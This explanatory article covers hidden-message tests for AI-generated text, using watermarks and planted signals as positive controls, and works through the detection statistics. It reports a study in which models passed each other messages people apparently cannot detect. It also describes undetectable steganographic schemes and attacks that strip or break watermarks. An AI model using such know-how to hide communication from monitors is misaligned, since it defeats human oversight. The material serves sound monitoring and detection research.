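# Planted channels and watermarks as positive controls for hidden-message tests

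## Why does a test for hidden messages need a planted one?

A planted channel is a hidden signal that experimenters put into text or images, so they know it is there and how strong it is. Researchers use planted channels to check tests for hidden messages, much as a laboratory checks a drug test on a urine sample it has spiked. The spiked sample is a positive control, which means it is known to contain what the test is meant to detect. Positive controls matter most when somebody claims that AI-generated material carries a secret code and a test of that claim finds nothing.

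Suppose a user becomes convinced that a chatbot's replies carry a code in their choice of words. A researcher counts how often each word occurs in a thousand replies and finds no significant difference from ordinary prose. Two explanations fit this null result. The replies may contain no hidden channel, or they may contain one that word counts cannot detect, because the code is too faint for a thousand replies or lies elsewhere, such as in the punctuation. Studying the same counts further will not help, since both explanations predict them. So the researcher writes a code of the claimed kind into fresh replies and repeats the test. If the test detects the planted code, it should also have detected a claimed code of that kind and strength, so the null result is some evidence that the original replies contained no such code. If it misses the planted code, the test is too weak to show whether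 the chatbot's replies contain one.

Fortune (2026) described reports that bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were planning a secret language to avoid humans. It compared them with misleading headlines from 2017 about Facebook's negotiating chatbots, which had developed a shorthand because their training didn't reward them for sticking to English. But normal-looking text is only weak evidence that there is no hidden message. Live Science reported on a study by Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI in which a model that had been given a fondness for owls wrote training data for another model, some of it only three-digit numbers. The study concluded that models can pass each other messages that people apparently cannot detect.

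### Detecting a message and decoding it

Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking material so that nobody notices it, whereas cryptography scrambles a message without hiding that it exists. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes ten Russian spies, arrested by the FBI in 2010, whose ring had encoded its communications in the pixels of harmless-looking pictures on public websites. The hidden content is called the payload and is usually measured in bits. Many schemes also use a key, a secret value that determines where or how the message is hidden. A watermark, a related technique, is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that the holder of a key can check for. It may carry no payload beyond its own presence, and its makers need not keep its existence secret.

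Press reports had claimed that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, downloaded two million images from eBay auctions and examined them in two stages. First, their program Stegdetect checked the images for signs of hidden data. A JPEG file stores a picture as a long list of coefficients, and the popular hiding programs of the time overwrote the lowest bit of many of them. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so writing it into the file evens out the frequencies of neighbouring coefficient values. Stegdetect tested for that evenness and flagged about 17,000 images. A second program, Stegbreak, then tried to open flagged files with passwords from a dictionary.

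Stegdetect is a detection test, which checks whether a hidden signal is present. Stegbreak is a decoding test, which tries to recover the payload. A readable payload is far better evidence of a hidden message than a statistical flag, but a failed decoding is weaker evidence of its absence than it seems, because decoding can fail when the tester has the wrong method or password. A tester who can detect planted messages can't necessarily decode them, so each stage needs its own positive controls. For Stegbreak, Provos and Honeyman included "tracer images" in every job to check that all the computers sharing the work were doing it correctly. The program found the tracers' passwords but no genuine messages.

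Provos and Honeyman gave three possible explanations for this: hardly anybody used steganography on the internet, people used systems that the tools could not detect, or they chose passwords that no dictionary attack would guess. They favoured the first because an earlier study had found that nearly a quarter of passwords could be guessed, so the attack should have opened at least a few real messages. This argument is sensible, but it depends on assumptions about users. The tracers showed only that the computers could open an image whose password was in the dictionary.

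*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) notes that current approaches to detecting hidden messages from language models rely on heuristics, such as whether a model's written reasoning looks illegible or suspicious to another model. The miss rate of such a heuristic is unknown until someone tests it on planted messages.

### Four outcomes, and why unmarked samples matter too

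Any detection test that returns a yes or a no can end in four ways.

| | Test flags the sample | Test does not flag the sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample holds a channel** | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| **Sample holds no channel** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct clearance |

The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of samples that hold a channel. Power is the number of hits divided by the same total, or one minus the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of samples without a channel. To compute any of these, the tester must know whether each sample holds a channel. Nobody knows this for the contested material, so the tester has to get the rates from samples with a known history.

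Provos and Honeyman measured Stegdetect's miss rates using about 1,500 photographs taken with one digital camera. Stegdetect missed about 2% of the messages embedded by the hiding program JSteg, between 15% and 60% of those from JPHide, and around 60% of those from an early version of OutGuess. Its power was therefore about 98% against JSteg but only about 40% against the early OutGuess. It could not detect a later version of OutGuess at all, because that version preserved the statistics Stegdetect examined. Shorter messages were also harder to detect because they disturb an image less. "The power of the test" therefore means its power against a stated kind of channel at a stated strength. Working out how much text a tester needs to reach a given power is a separate calculation.

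For some channels, a test's power cannot exceed that of guessing. According to Scientific American, the cryptographer Christian Cachin showed that statistical analysis is useless when texts with a message and texts without one follow exactly the same probability distribution. A test that sees only the text must then flag both kinds at the same rate, so a test set to raise false alarms on 5% of unmarked samples will catch 5% of the marked ones. Human writing is too messy for a sender to imitate that exactly. A language model, however, draws its words from probabilities that a program can compute, and Samuel Sokota, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues used this to design a scheme that meets Cachin's standard. Against such a scheme, a null result from a tester without the key gives no evidence that a message is absent, however large the sample.

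A tester needs to know a test's false positive rate as well as its power. A rule that flags every sample has a power of 100% and passes every positive control, and real tests can come close to this. When Stegbreak guessed passwords for OutGuess files, it could check each guess against little more than a plausible message length and some rough tests of randomness. With a large dictionary, it produced candidate passwords for every image, so anyone who tried it only on planted messages would have seen an answer each time. People who look for codes in prose run the same risk when they allow themselves enough ways of reading a text.

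Testers therefore also run negative controls, samples known to lack a channel, and count the false alarms. These samples should come from the same kind of source as the contested material. Stegdetect raised no false alarms on the camera photographs, but it flagged roughly 1% of the eBay images, and Provos and Honeyman judged most of those flags to be false. Many of the web images were of much lower quality than the camera photographs, and drawings or pictures with plain backgrounds could trigger false alarms.

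Arora (2026), in *Why goblins and gremlins suddenly showed up in ChatGPT replies*, reports that users noticed mythical creatures appearing in the model's answers, and that OpenAI found mentions of "goblin" had risen by about 175%. The company traced the habit to training that had rewarded playful language for a personality setting called "Nerdy". A detection test that compared the new replies with older ones could well have flagged this real difference, even though it carried no hidden message. A tester who also checked unmarked text from a model with the same training habits would have found goblins there too, and so would have had reason not to read them as a code.

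### Drug trials and the finding of no difference

Medical researchers worked out the same logic for null results in clinical trials. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an international regulatory guideline known as E10, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

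Suppose a trial compares a new antidepressant with an established one, and the patients in both groups improve equally. Both drugs may work, or neither may have had any effect in this trial because the patients would have recovered anyway or did not take their pills. ICH points out that the two treatments would look similar in either case, so finding no difference is evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have shown a difference. The worry is practical, because the ICH guideline lists depression among the conditions for which drugs of proven effect regularly fail to beat a placebo.

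Researchers can check whether a trial is able to detect an effective drug by including a placebo group as well as the established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial has this ability, called assay sensitivity, and a new drug's failure to beat the placebo then counts against the new drug. In a test for hidden messages, the planted channel corresponds to the established drug, unmarked text to the placebo, and the contested material to the new drug.

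ICH also cautions that good results in earlier trials do not guarantee that the current trial can distinguish a working drug from a useless one, because its patients or conduct may differ. For the same reason, a detector's published power on someone else's text is a poor substitute for planted messages tested alongside the contested samples.

### A fake wave and the point of blinding

In 2010 the physicists who ran the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy tested themselves with "blind injections", simulated signals that were not marked in the data. Nobody had yet directly detected a gravitational wave, a faint stretching of space that distant collisions send out. The teams already added simulated signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, but they clearly marked the times of those injections. In an earlier run, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave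 bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the number of blind injections was small, possibly zero, and the analysts learned it only after the search. According to the slides *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, three or four people knew the secret and recorded it in an "envelope". The data files also kept a trace of any injection, so the analysts worked under an honour code not to look there.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in gravitational-wave data. The analysts needed to know how often noise alone would produce a signal that strong. They had no wave-free detector to use as a negative control, so they made a control from their own data. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations (2011) describe how they shifted one detector's record in time against the other's by more than a wave would need to travel between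 the sites. No real wave could then line up in both records, so any match was due to chance. Repeated shifts of four months of data gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation, with five coincidences at least as loud as the candidate, or one every 40,000 years. After allowing for the six categories of event in which such a candidate might have appeared, the rate was about one every 7,000 years.

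The scientists wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, they opened the envelope in front of about 300 colleagues on 14 March 2011 and learned that the signal had been planted.

Blinding means keeping people ignorant of which samples are controls. LIGO (2017), in retrospective slides, describes two temptations it guards against. An analyst hoping for a Nobel Prize would be tempted to work all night building the case for the event, while one who assumed it was fake would be tempted to reject it and stop working. Not knowing gave both a reason for doubt. It also mattered that there might be no plants, because people who are sure that something is there may keep adjusting the search until they find it. ICH describes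 the same hazard in clinical trials, where knowing who received which treatment can affect how hard investigators pursue data, which results they include and which statistical analysis they choose.

In a test for hidden messages, a reader who knows which replies contain the planted message will tend to read them more patiently and try more decodings. The measured power then overstates the test's power on the contested replies, which don't get the same effort. Someone else can prevent this by mixing planted, unmarked and contested samples under neutral labels, and revealing which is which only once the scores are final.

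Measuring power takes more than a single blind plant, so the gravitational-wave teams also added many simulated signals in software and recorded what share the search recovered at each distance. With the fake removed, the 2009–2010 run contained no detections, and the teams used the recovery figures to turn that null result into an upper limit on how often such collisions happen. Plants can also be faulty. The injection team had used old software with two errors, so the blind plant resembled a pair of black holes instead of a neutron star and a black hole, and seemed to come from the wrong part of the sky.

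Other planted signals were ones that the searches could not detect. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that in an earlier run, the search for colliding pairs missed a blind injection that imitated a short burst, a kind of signal it was not designed to find. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran modern software over old data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Only one LIGO detector had been running at the time, and the methods of 2007 required a match between at least two, so those searches could not have detected this signal. The team then checked the detector's hardware records and found a matching injection that nobody had entered in the public list.

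## How does a watermark serve as a planted signal of known strength?

The gravitational-wave teams could measure what their searches missed by adding simulated signals of any loudness to the data. A watermark lets a tester do much the same with text, because the tester sets the strength of the pattern in the model's word choices beforehand.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step, the model gives every token a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

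Often several tokens would do equally well as the next token in a text. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number determines which one is chosen. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when only one is. A watermark works by steering these random draws, so it needs entropy.

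### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that researchers still use as a yardstick for newer ones. For each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the model as usual and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
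3. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest.
4. It adds a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green. With δ = 2, the odds go from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so the program picks "overcast" 88% of the time. The split between green and red tokens changes with the preceding word, so "grey" may get the bonus elsewhere.

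The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key will hit the green list with about a share γ of tokens, by luck alone. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

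Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, with γ, the fraction of the vocabulary marked green, set to 0.25. By chance, about 36 × 0.25 = 9 tokens would be green, but the passage has 28. The standard deviation is the square root of 36 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 2.6, so the surplus of 19 gives a z-score of about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4). A score that high would occur by chance less than once in a trillion texts. The model's unmarked answer to the same prompt had a z-score of 0.31. If the tester flags only texts with z above 4, the formula predicts about three false alarms in 100,000 unmarked texts.

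That prediction assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, but repeated text violates this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the test counts that one coincidence twenty times in an article that repeats the full name twenty times, which may produce a false positive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

The bonus δ sets the strength of the watermark. The figures below come from passages of about 200 tokens generated by OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards, with γ = 0.5 and about 500 passages per row. The detector flagged none of the human-written comparison texts in these runs.

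| Bonus δ | Miss rate, threshold z = 4 | Miss rate, threshold z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A tester can start with a watermark that the detector almost always catches and weaken it until the detector begins to fail. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) points out that when δ, which sets the watermark's strength, is high, the program picks only green tokens and the text gets worse. A test might then detect the bad prose instead of the watermark's pattern.

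### Watermarks that change only the source of the randomness

Other schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged but replace the random number that picks each token with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Aaronson described this idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. The output looks as random as before to a reader without the key.

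Aaronson later called it the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme" in his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. In its usual form, the key gives every token a number u between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and u = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and u = 0.7. Then u^(1/p) is about 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the program picks "grey". Over all possible keys, it picks "grey" exactly 40% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of u, so a detector with the key can recompute those values and find that their total is larger than expected by chance. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

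Under this scheme, the same key and prompt always give the same reply, so a tester who asks one question a thousand times to produce controls gets a thousand identical replies. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, avoided this by using one long list of secret random numbers as the key and starting each reply at a random place in the list. Their detector slides the text along the list to find the best fit, and it tolerates missing or extra words. To judge whether the fit is too good to be luck, it draws many fresh random lists and records how often one of them fits the text as well as the real key. This makes a negative control out of the contested text itself, much as LIGO's analysts made one out of their own data by shifting one detector's record in time.

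Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains it with three rounds. The key and the last four tokens determine three bits for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round. The program draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher bit for that round advances, and a coin toss breaks ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

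The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would call for about a billion candidates per token. A program can skip the drawing and work out what each round does to the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p\,(1 + g - r)$$

Here g is the token's bit for the round and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. In the earlier example, "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4. If only "grey" has a 1, then r = 0.4 and "grey" rises to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. If only "overcast" has a 1, then r = 0.6 and "grey" falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both have a 1 or both have a 0, "grey" stays at 0.4. The four cases are equally likely and their average is 0.4, so the round favours neither word in the long run. Dathathri and colleagues call a scheme with this property non-distortionary.

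To detect the mark, a program with the key looks up the bits of the tokens in the text and takes their mean. Unmarked text averages one half, and marked text averages more. The size of the increase depends on how often the two candidates in a match are different words. If they are the same word, the winner's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they differ, the winner's bit is 1 whenever either candidate has a 1, which happens three times in four. When the model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the candidates differ 48% of the time, and the winner's bit averages 0.62 in the first round. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, they differ only 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505, which is almost indistinguishable from that of unmarked text.

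Each round also uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds leave a fainter trace. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) argues that this decline is unavoidable in every existing distortion-free watermark built in layers. A simple mean gives the faint late rounds the same weight as the strong early ones. In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) prove that this makes the mean score vulnerable as rounds are added, and they built an attack that breaks the watermark by inflating the number of rounds. They also prove that detection works best when each bit has a 50% chance of being 1. They call their work the first theoretical analysis of the system, although Dathathri and colleagues had already derived how a round's strength depends on entropy.

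Omidi and colleagues found that a Bayesian score, which estimates the probability that a text carries the mark, is more robust to extra rounds. But the score requires training on samples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids it because a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation, and instead uses a mean that gives early rounds more weight. How much the weighting helps is unclear. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that it improves detection, while *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighted and plain versions perform about equally, especially when the model's settings allow more random choices.

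The number of rounds is therefore a poor way to set the strength of the planted signal. More rounds can make the signal harder to find with one score and easier with another, so a miss rate for SynthID-Text means little unless the tester also states which score was used. The green-list bonus is simpler to use for making a series of plants that range from faint to obvious.

### What makes a watermark a good control

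A tester can adjust the strength of a watermark, then use the key to score every marked sample before the experiment and confirm that each one holds a signal of the intended size. This check could catch a faulty plant like LIGO's blind injection, which came out wrong because of errors in old software. The tester can also produce as many samples as the test needs, because the program marks text as it writes it.

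The tester can also run the same model on the same prompts with the watermark switched off, which gives a set of unmarked text that differs from the marked set only in the watermark. The watermark literature often uses a looser comparison. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured false alarms on human-written news text, and Dathathri and colleagues used human answers to questions from an internet forum. The looser comparison hardly matters for a detector with the key, since neither human writing nor unmarked model text depends on the key, but it matters a great deal for a test of a claimed code, because such a test usually runs without a key and looks for anything unusual. If its unmarked samples come from people and its marked samples from a model, the test can score well by detecting the model's habits, such as frequent mentions of goblins, rather than the watermark.

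Dathathri and colleagues ran a matched comparison to check whether the watermark harmed quality. They sent a random share of queries to a marked version of Google's Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unmarked one, about 20 million responses in all. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a separate test, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers from a smaller model side by side saw no significant difference in quality. This similarity is useful in a planted signal, because a reader who could spot the marked samples by their style would no longer be testing for the hidden signal. However, some watermarks match ordinary text so closely that nobody can find them without the key, which makes them poor plants for a test that doesn't use the key.

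A standard watermark can serve as a control only for detection tests. SynthID-Text, for example, is a "zero-bit" mark in the terminology of *MirrorMark* (2026), so it has no payload to recover. Checking a decoding test requires a variant with a payload. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to carry 16, 32 or 64 bits. This version was most detectable at about 100 rounds, many more than the original needed.

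### What weakens the signal

Predictable text is the main problem. If the model is 99% sure of a word and that word is red, a bonus of δ = 2 for green words still leaves it with a 93% chance, even if every alternative is green. The same δ can therefore produce signals of very different strengths. Among the passages Kirchenbauer and colleagues published with δ = 2, a continuation of an article about the Bee Gees scored z = 12.73, while a hockey report in a rigid template scored 2.40, too low to detect. A rugby story scored −1.13, slightly below the zero expected by chance, because the model reproduced a player's quotation almost word for word from the original article.

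They also worked out how many green tokens to expect, using a measure they call spike entropy:

$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}$$

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, c is about 0.76. S then ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to nearly 1, when the probabilities are evenly spread. The expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × T × S. The experimental passages had 200 tokens and an average S of 0.807, so the expected number was at least 142, more than the roughly 128 needed to reach z = 4. The actual average was 159.5. The rugby passage had S = 0.58, near the minimum, which means the model had almost no choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that all the detector's misses were among the quarter of passages with the lowest spike entropy.

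Today's chatbots may be harder to watermark than the models in these experiments. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be surer of their next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which continue a given text, they could reliably detect their watermark in 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of them. On Alpaca-7B, which is trained to follow instructions, they could detect it in only about a quarter of the replies, whose median length was around 100 tokens. A tester who uses a δ from a 2023 paper on a current chatbot will probably get a weaker planted signal than the paper describes.

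Code and factual statements leave little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the examples of "2 + 2 =", which has one sensible continuation, and the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". In code, the watermark mostly has to rely on arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Proofreading also leaves little room, because the model chooses only the corrections. Short texts fail because they contain too few choices for a surplus to stand out.

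Editing weakens the watermark in two ways. A changed token may no longer be green, and the change also alters the green list for the next token, because the detector builds each list from the preceding token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, with γ = 0.5. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can leave at most 400 no longer green, and the remaining 600 still give z = 6.3. Without knowing the lists, an editor who changes 200 tokens loses only about 200 green ones, which leaves z near 19. SynthID-Text computes its bits from the previous four tokens, so a single change can also affect the next four. Paraphrasing with another AI model does much more damage, and Aaronson conceded that his scheme would not survive it.

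Small formatting changes can also weaken a watermark. Replacing a line break can change how a program divides the next word into tokens, and the detector then looks up the wrong entries. A tester who strips the formatting from all samples might therefore weaken the planted signals without noticing. It is safer to strip the formatting first, then use the key to check that the signal is still there before running the test.

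### Watermarks already in commercial text

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text since 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026, and a help article first disclosed the plan on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later, the company said it uses a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Users cannot turn it off, according to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

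By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for every Claude model in its table, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply in Claude's own apps, through its API, and generally on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or similar settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Before 10 November, the table showed no text watermark for several of these models, including Opus 4.6. Text from the same model may therefore carry a watermark or not, depending on the month it was generated.

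Outsiders can't easily check watermarks. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to selected companies and to eligible groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, while others can register their interest. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini returned only a yes or a no, without the underlying score, though the open-source version of SynthID-Text does give scores. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson recalls that OpenAI hesitated to offer a public detector because attackers could use it too.

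About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, including several other major AI developers. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* described Anthropic as the first major laboratory to implement the text rule and predicted that others would follow soon. Google and OpenAI have adopted SynthID marks for images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026), but this doesn't show whether either company marks its text.

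### What this does to baselines

Text from a current commercial model may therefore be a bad negative control, because replies collected as "unmarked" samples may already hold a hidden signal. A test that counts how often each word occurs should hardly be affected, because a non-distortionary watermark favours no word in the long run. A test that compares many replies to the same prompt is more likely to be affected. In the configuration that Dathathri and colleagues used, the key gives the same bits whenever the same four tokens come up in a new reply, so it biases the choice of the next word in the same way each time. They acknowledge that this makes replies somewhat less varied.

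*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) shows that a tester without the key can detect this signal. Its test sends a model many carefully chosen queries and looks for a consistent bias in what follows particular words. The test detected SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, an open Google model to which the researchers had added the watermark, with a median p-value that rounded to 0.000 over 100 runs. It found no sign of the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's API, which was consistent with Google's statement that the web and app versions carried it. Whether a baseline is free of the watermark can therefore depend on how the tester accesses the model.

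Suppose somebody claims that a Claude model's recent replies contain a code, and a tester compares them with replies the same model wrote before Anthropic added a watermark. A sensitive test may find a real difference, but that difference may be the watermark. If the tester compares them with other recent replies instead, both sets carry the watermark. A test for any departure from ordinary random choice will then flag many of the supposed negatives. The tester will raise the threshold to stop these apparent false alarms, which will make the test less likely to detect the claimed code if it exists.

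A tester can run an open model without a watermark to get samples known to be unmarked, but that model's writing habits differ from the commercial model's. Archived replies from the commercial model avoid this mismatch and can serve as unmarked samples if they date from before watermarking began. The best available option seems to be using both and recording the model, date, access route and settings for every sample.

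Commercial watermarks also show that a real statistical pattern in AI text need not carry a message. Somebody who found the bias in Claude's word choices would be right that the text contains a deliberate, hidden, keyed signal. According to Anthropic, the signal doesn't identify any user, organisation or chat, and the key reveals only how likely it is that Claude helped to write the text. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, because the 64-bit variants of SynthID-Text show that similar methods can carry a payload, and a detection test alone can't show whether a watermark has one.

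## How much text and how strong a signal does a test need?

A test that detects a planted signal may miss a fainter one, and the claimed channel may be fainter than the planted signal. To find where a test begins to fail, a tester plants the same kind of signal at several strengths, makes a batch of samples at each strength, and records what share of each batch the test flags. A plot of those shares against signal strength is called a power curve.

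In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested the green-list watermark at different values of δ, the bonus added to the scores of green tokens, which affects the watermark's strength. At each setting, they had a small chatbot, Guanaco-7B, answer 1,000 prompts ten times each. Their detector allowed one false alarm in 100,000 unmarked texts. They then replaced 30% of the tokens at random and ran the detector again.

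| Bonus δ | Caught, unedited | Caught after replacing 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 4 | 88% | 58% |

Replacing 30% of the tokens destroys more than 30% of the signal, because changing a token also alters the green list for the next one. Only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of tokens keep their signal.

### A power curve worked by hand

A tester can predict the curve for a green-list count. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, so the test flags any text with a z-score above 1.645. In 100 unmarked tokens, about 50 are green, with a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold is about 58.2 green tokens.

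Suppose the watermark raises the green rate to 60%. The average count in 100 tokens is then 60, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. The threshold is 0.36 standard deviations below the average, and 64% of a normal curve lies above that point, so the power is about 64%. With 200 tokens, the threshold is 111.6, the average is 120, and the power rises to 89%. With 400 tokens, the power is 99%.

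| Green rate | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Tokens for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 11% | 14% | 20% | 35% | 6,760 |
| 55% | 26% | 41% | 64% | 94% | 1,080 |
| 60% | 64% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% | 265 |
| 70% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62 |

These figures use the normal approximation, which is slightly off for short texts. Because token counts are whole numbers, a real test on 100 tokens would require 59 rather than 58.2, which lowers the false-positive rate to 4.4% and the power to 62%.

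The signals in all but the last row are faint compared with those in the watermark literature. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used δ = 2 and generated passages that were about 80% green. A δ of 0.41 gives a green rate of at most 60%, and a δ of 0.08 gives at most 52%. Predictable text lowers the rate further, so a tester should label each batch by the green rate it achieved rather than by its δ.

A tester without a key has no such formula, but can still get a curve from the planted batches by measuring every point on it.

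### Why a fainter signal needs so much more text

Let p be the green rate in marked text, γ the rate expected by chance and T the number of tokens. The surplus of green tokens is (p − γ)T on average, so the average z-score is

$$\frac{(p-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Text length enters only through its square root, because doubling the text doubles the surplus but also makes the fluctuations 1.41 times as large. If the surplus per token falls to a fifth, √T has to grow fivefold to make up for it, so the tester needs 25 times the text. The length required for a chosen power is

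$$T = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-\gamma}\right)^2$$

z_α is the threshold, and z_β is the number of standard deviations by which the average count must exceed it. Both are 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power. At a green rate of 60%, the numerator is 1.63 and the denominator is 0.1. Their ratio is 16.3, and squaring it gives about 265 tokens. At 52%, the denominator falls to 0.02 and the test needs about 6,760 tokens.

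Making the test stricter increases the required length much less. At a 60% green rate, lowering the false-positive rate to 1% raises the required length from 265 tokens to about 390, and a threshold of z = 4, or about one false alarm in 30,000 texts, raises it to about 790. In *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived a similar rule for a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In their approximation, the required length grows with the inverse square of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy quadruples the length. Cutting both error rates a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, only triples it.

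The same formula gives the detection limit, the weakest signal that a test catches at a stated power and false-positive rate. For 95% power and 5% false positives, the limit is a green rate of 61.5% in 200 tokens, 58.2% in 400, 55.2% in 1,000 and 51.6% in 10,000. A null result from 1,000 tokens is therefore good evidence against a code that makes 56% of tokens green, but poor evidence against one that makes 52% green, because the test would miss that code about two times in three.

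### When only some of the texts carry the signal

People who claim to see a code rarely say it is in every reply. Suppose a tester has 100 replies of 200 tokens each, and the code raises the green rate to 60% in a few of them. The tester could pool all 20,000 tokens into one count. If ten replies carry the code, the overall green rate is 51% and the test's power is 88%. If only five do, the rate is 50.5% and the power is 41%.

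Alternatively, the tester could score each reply separately and report a code if any reply exceeds the threshold. The threshold must then be stricter, because with 100 unmarked replies there are 100 chances of a false alarm. Requiring z above 3.29 gives each reply a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which keeps the rate for the whole set near 5%.

| Coded replies out of 100 | Power, all tokens pooled | Power, each reply scored separately |
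|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 32% |
| 5 | 41% | 85% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

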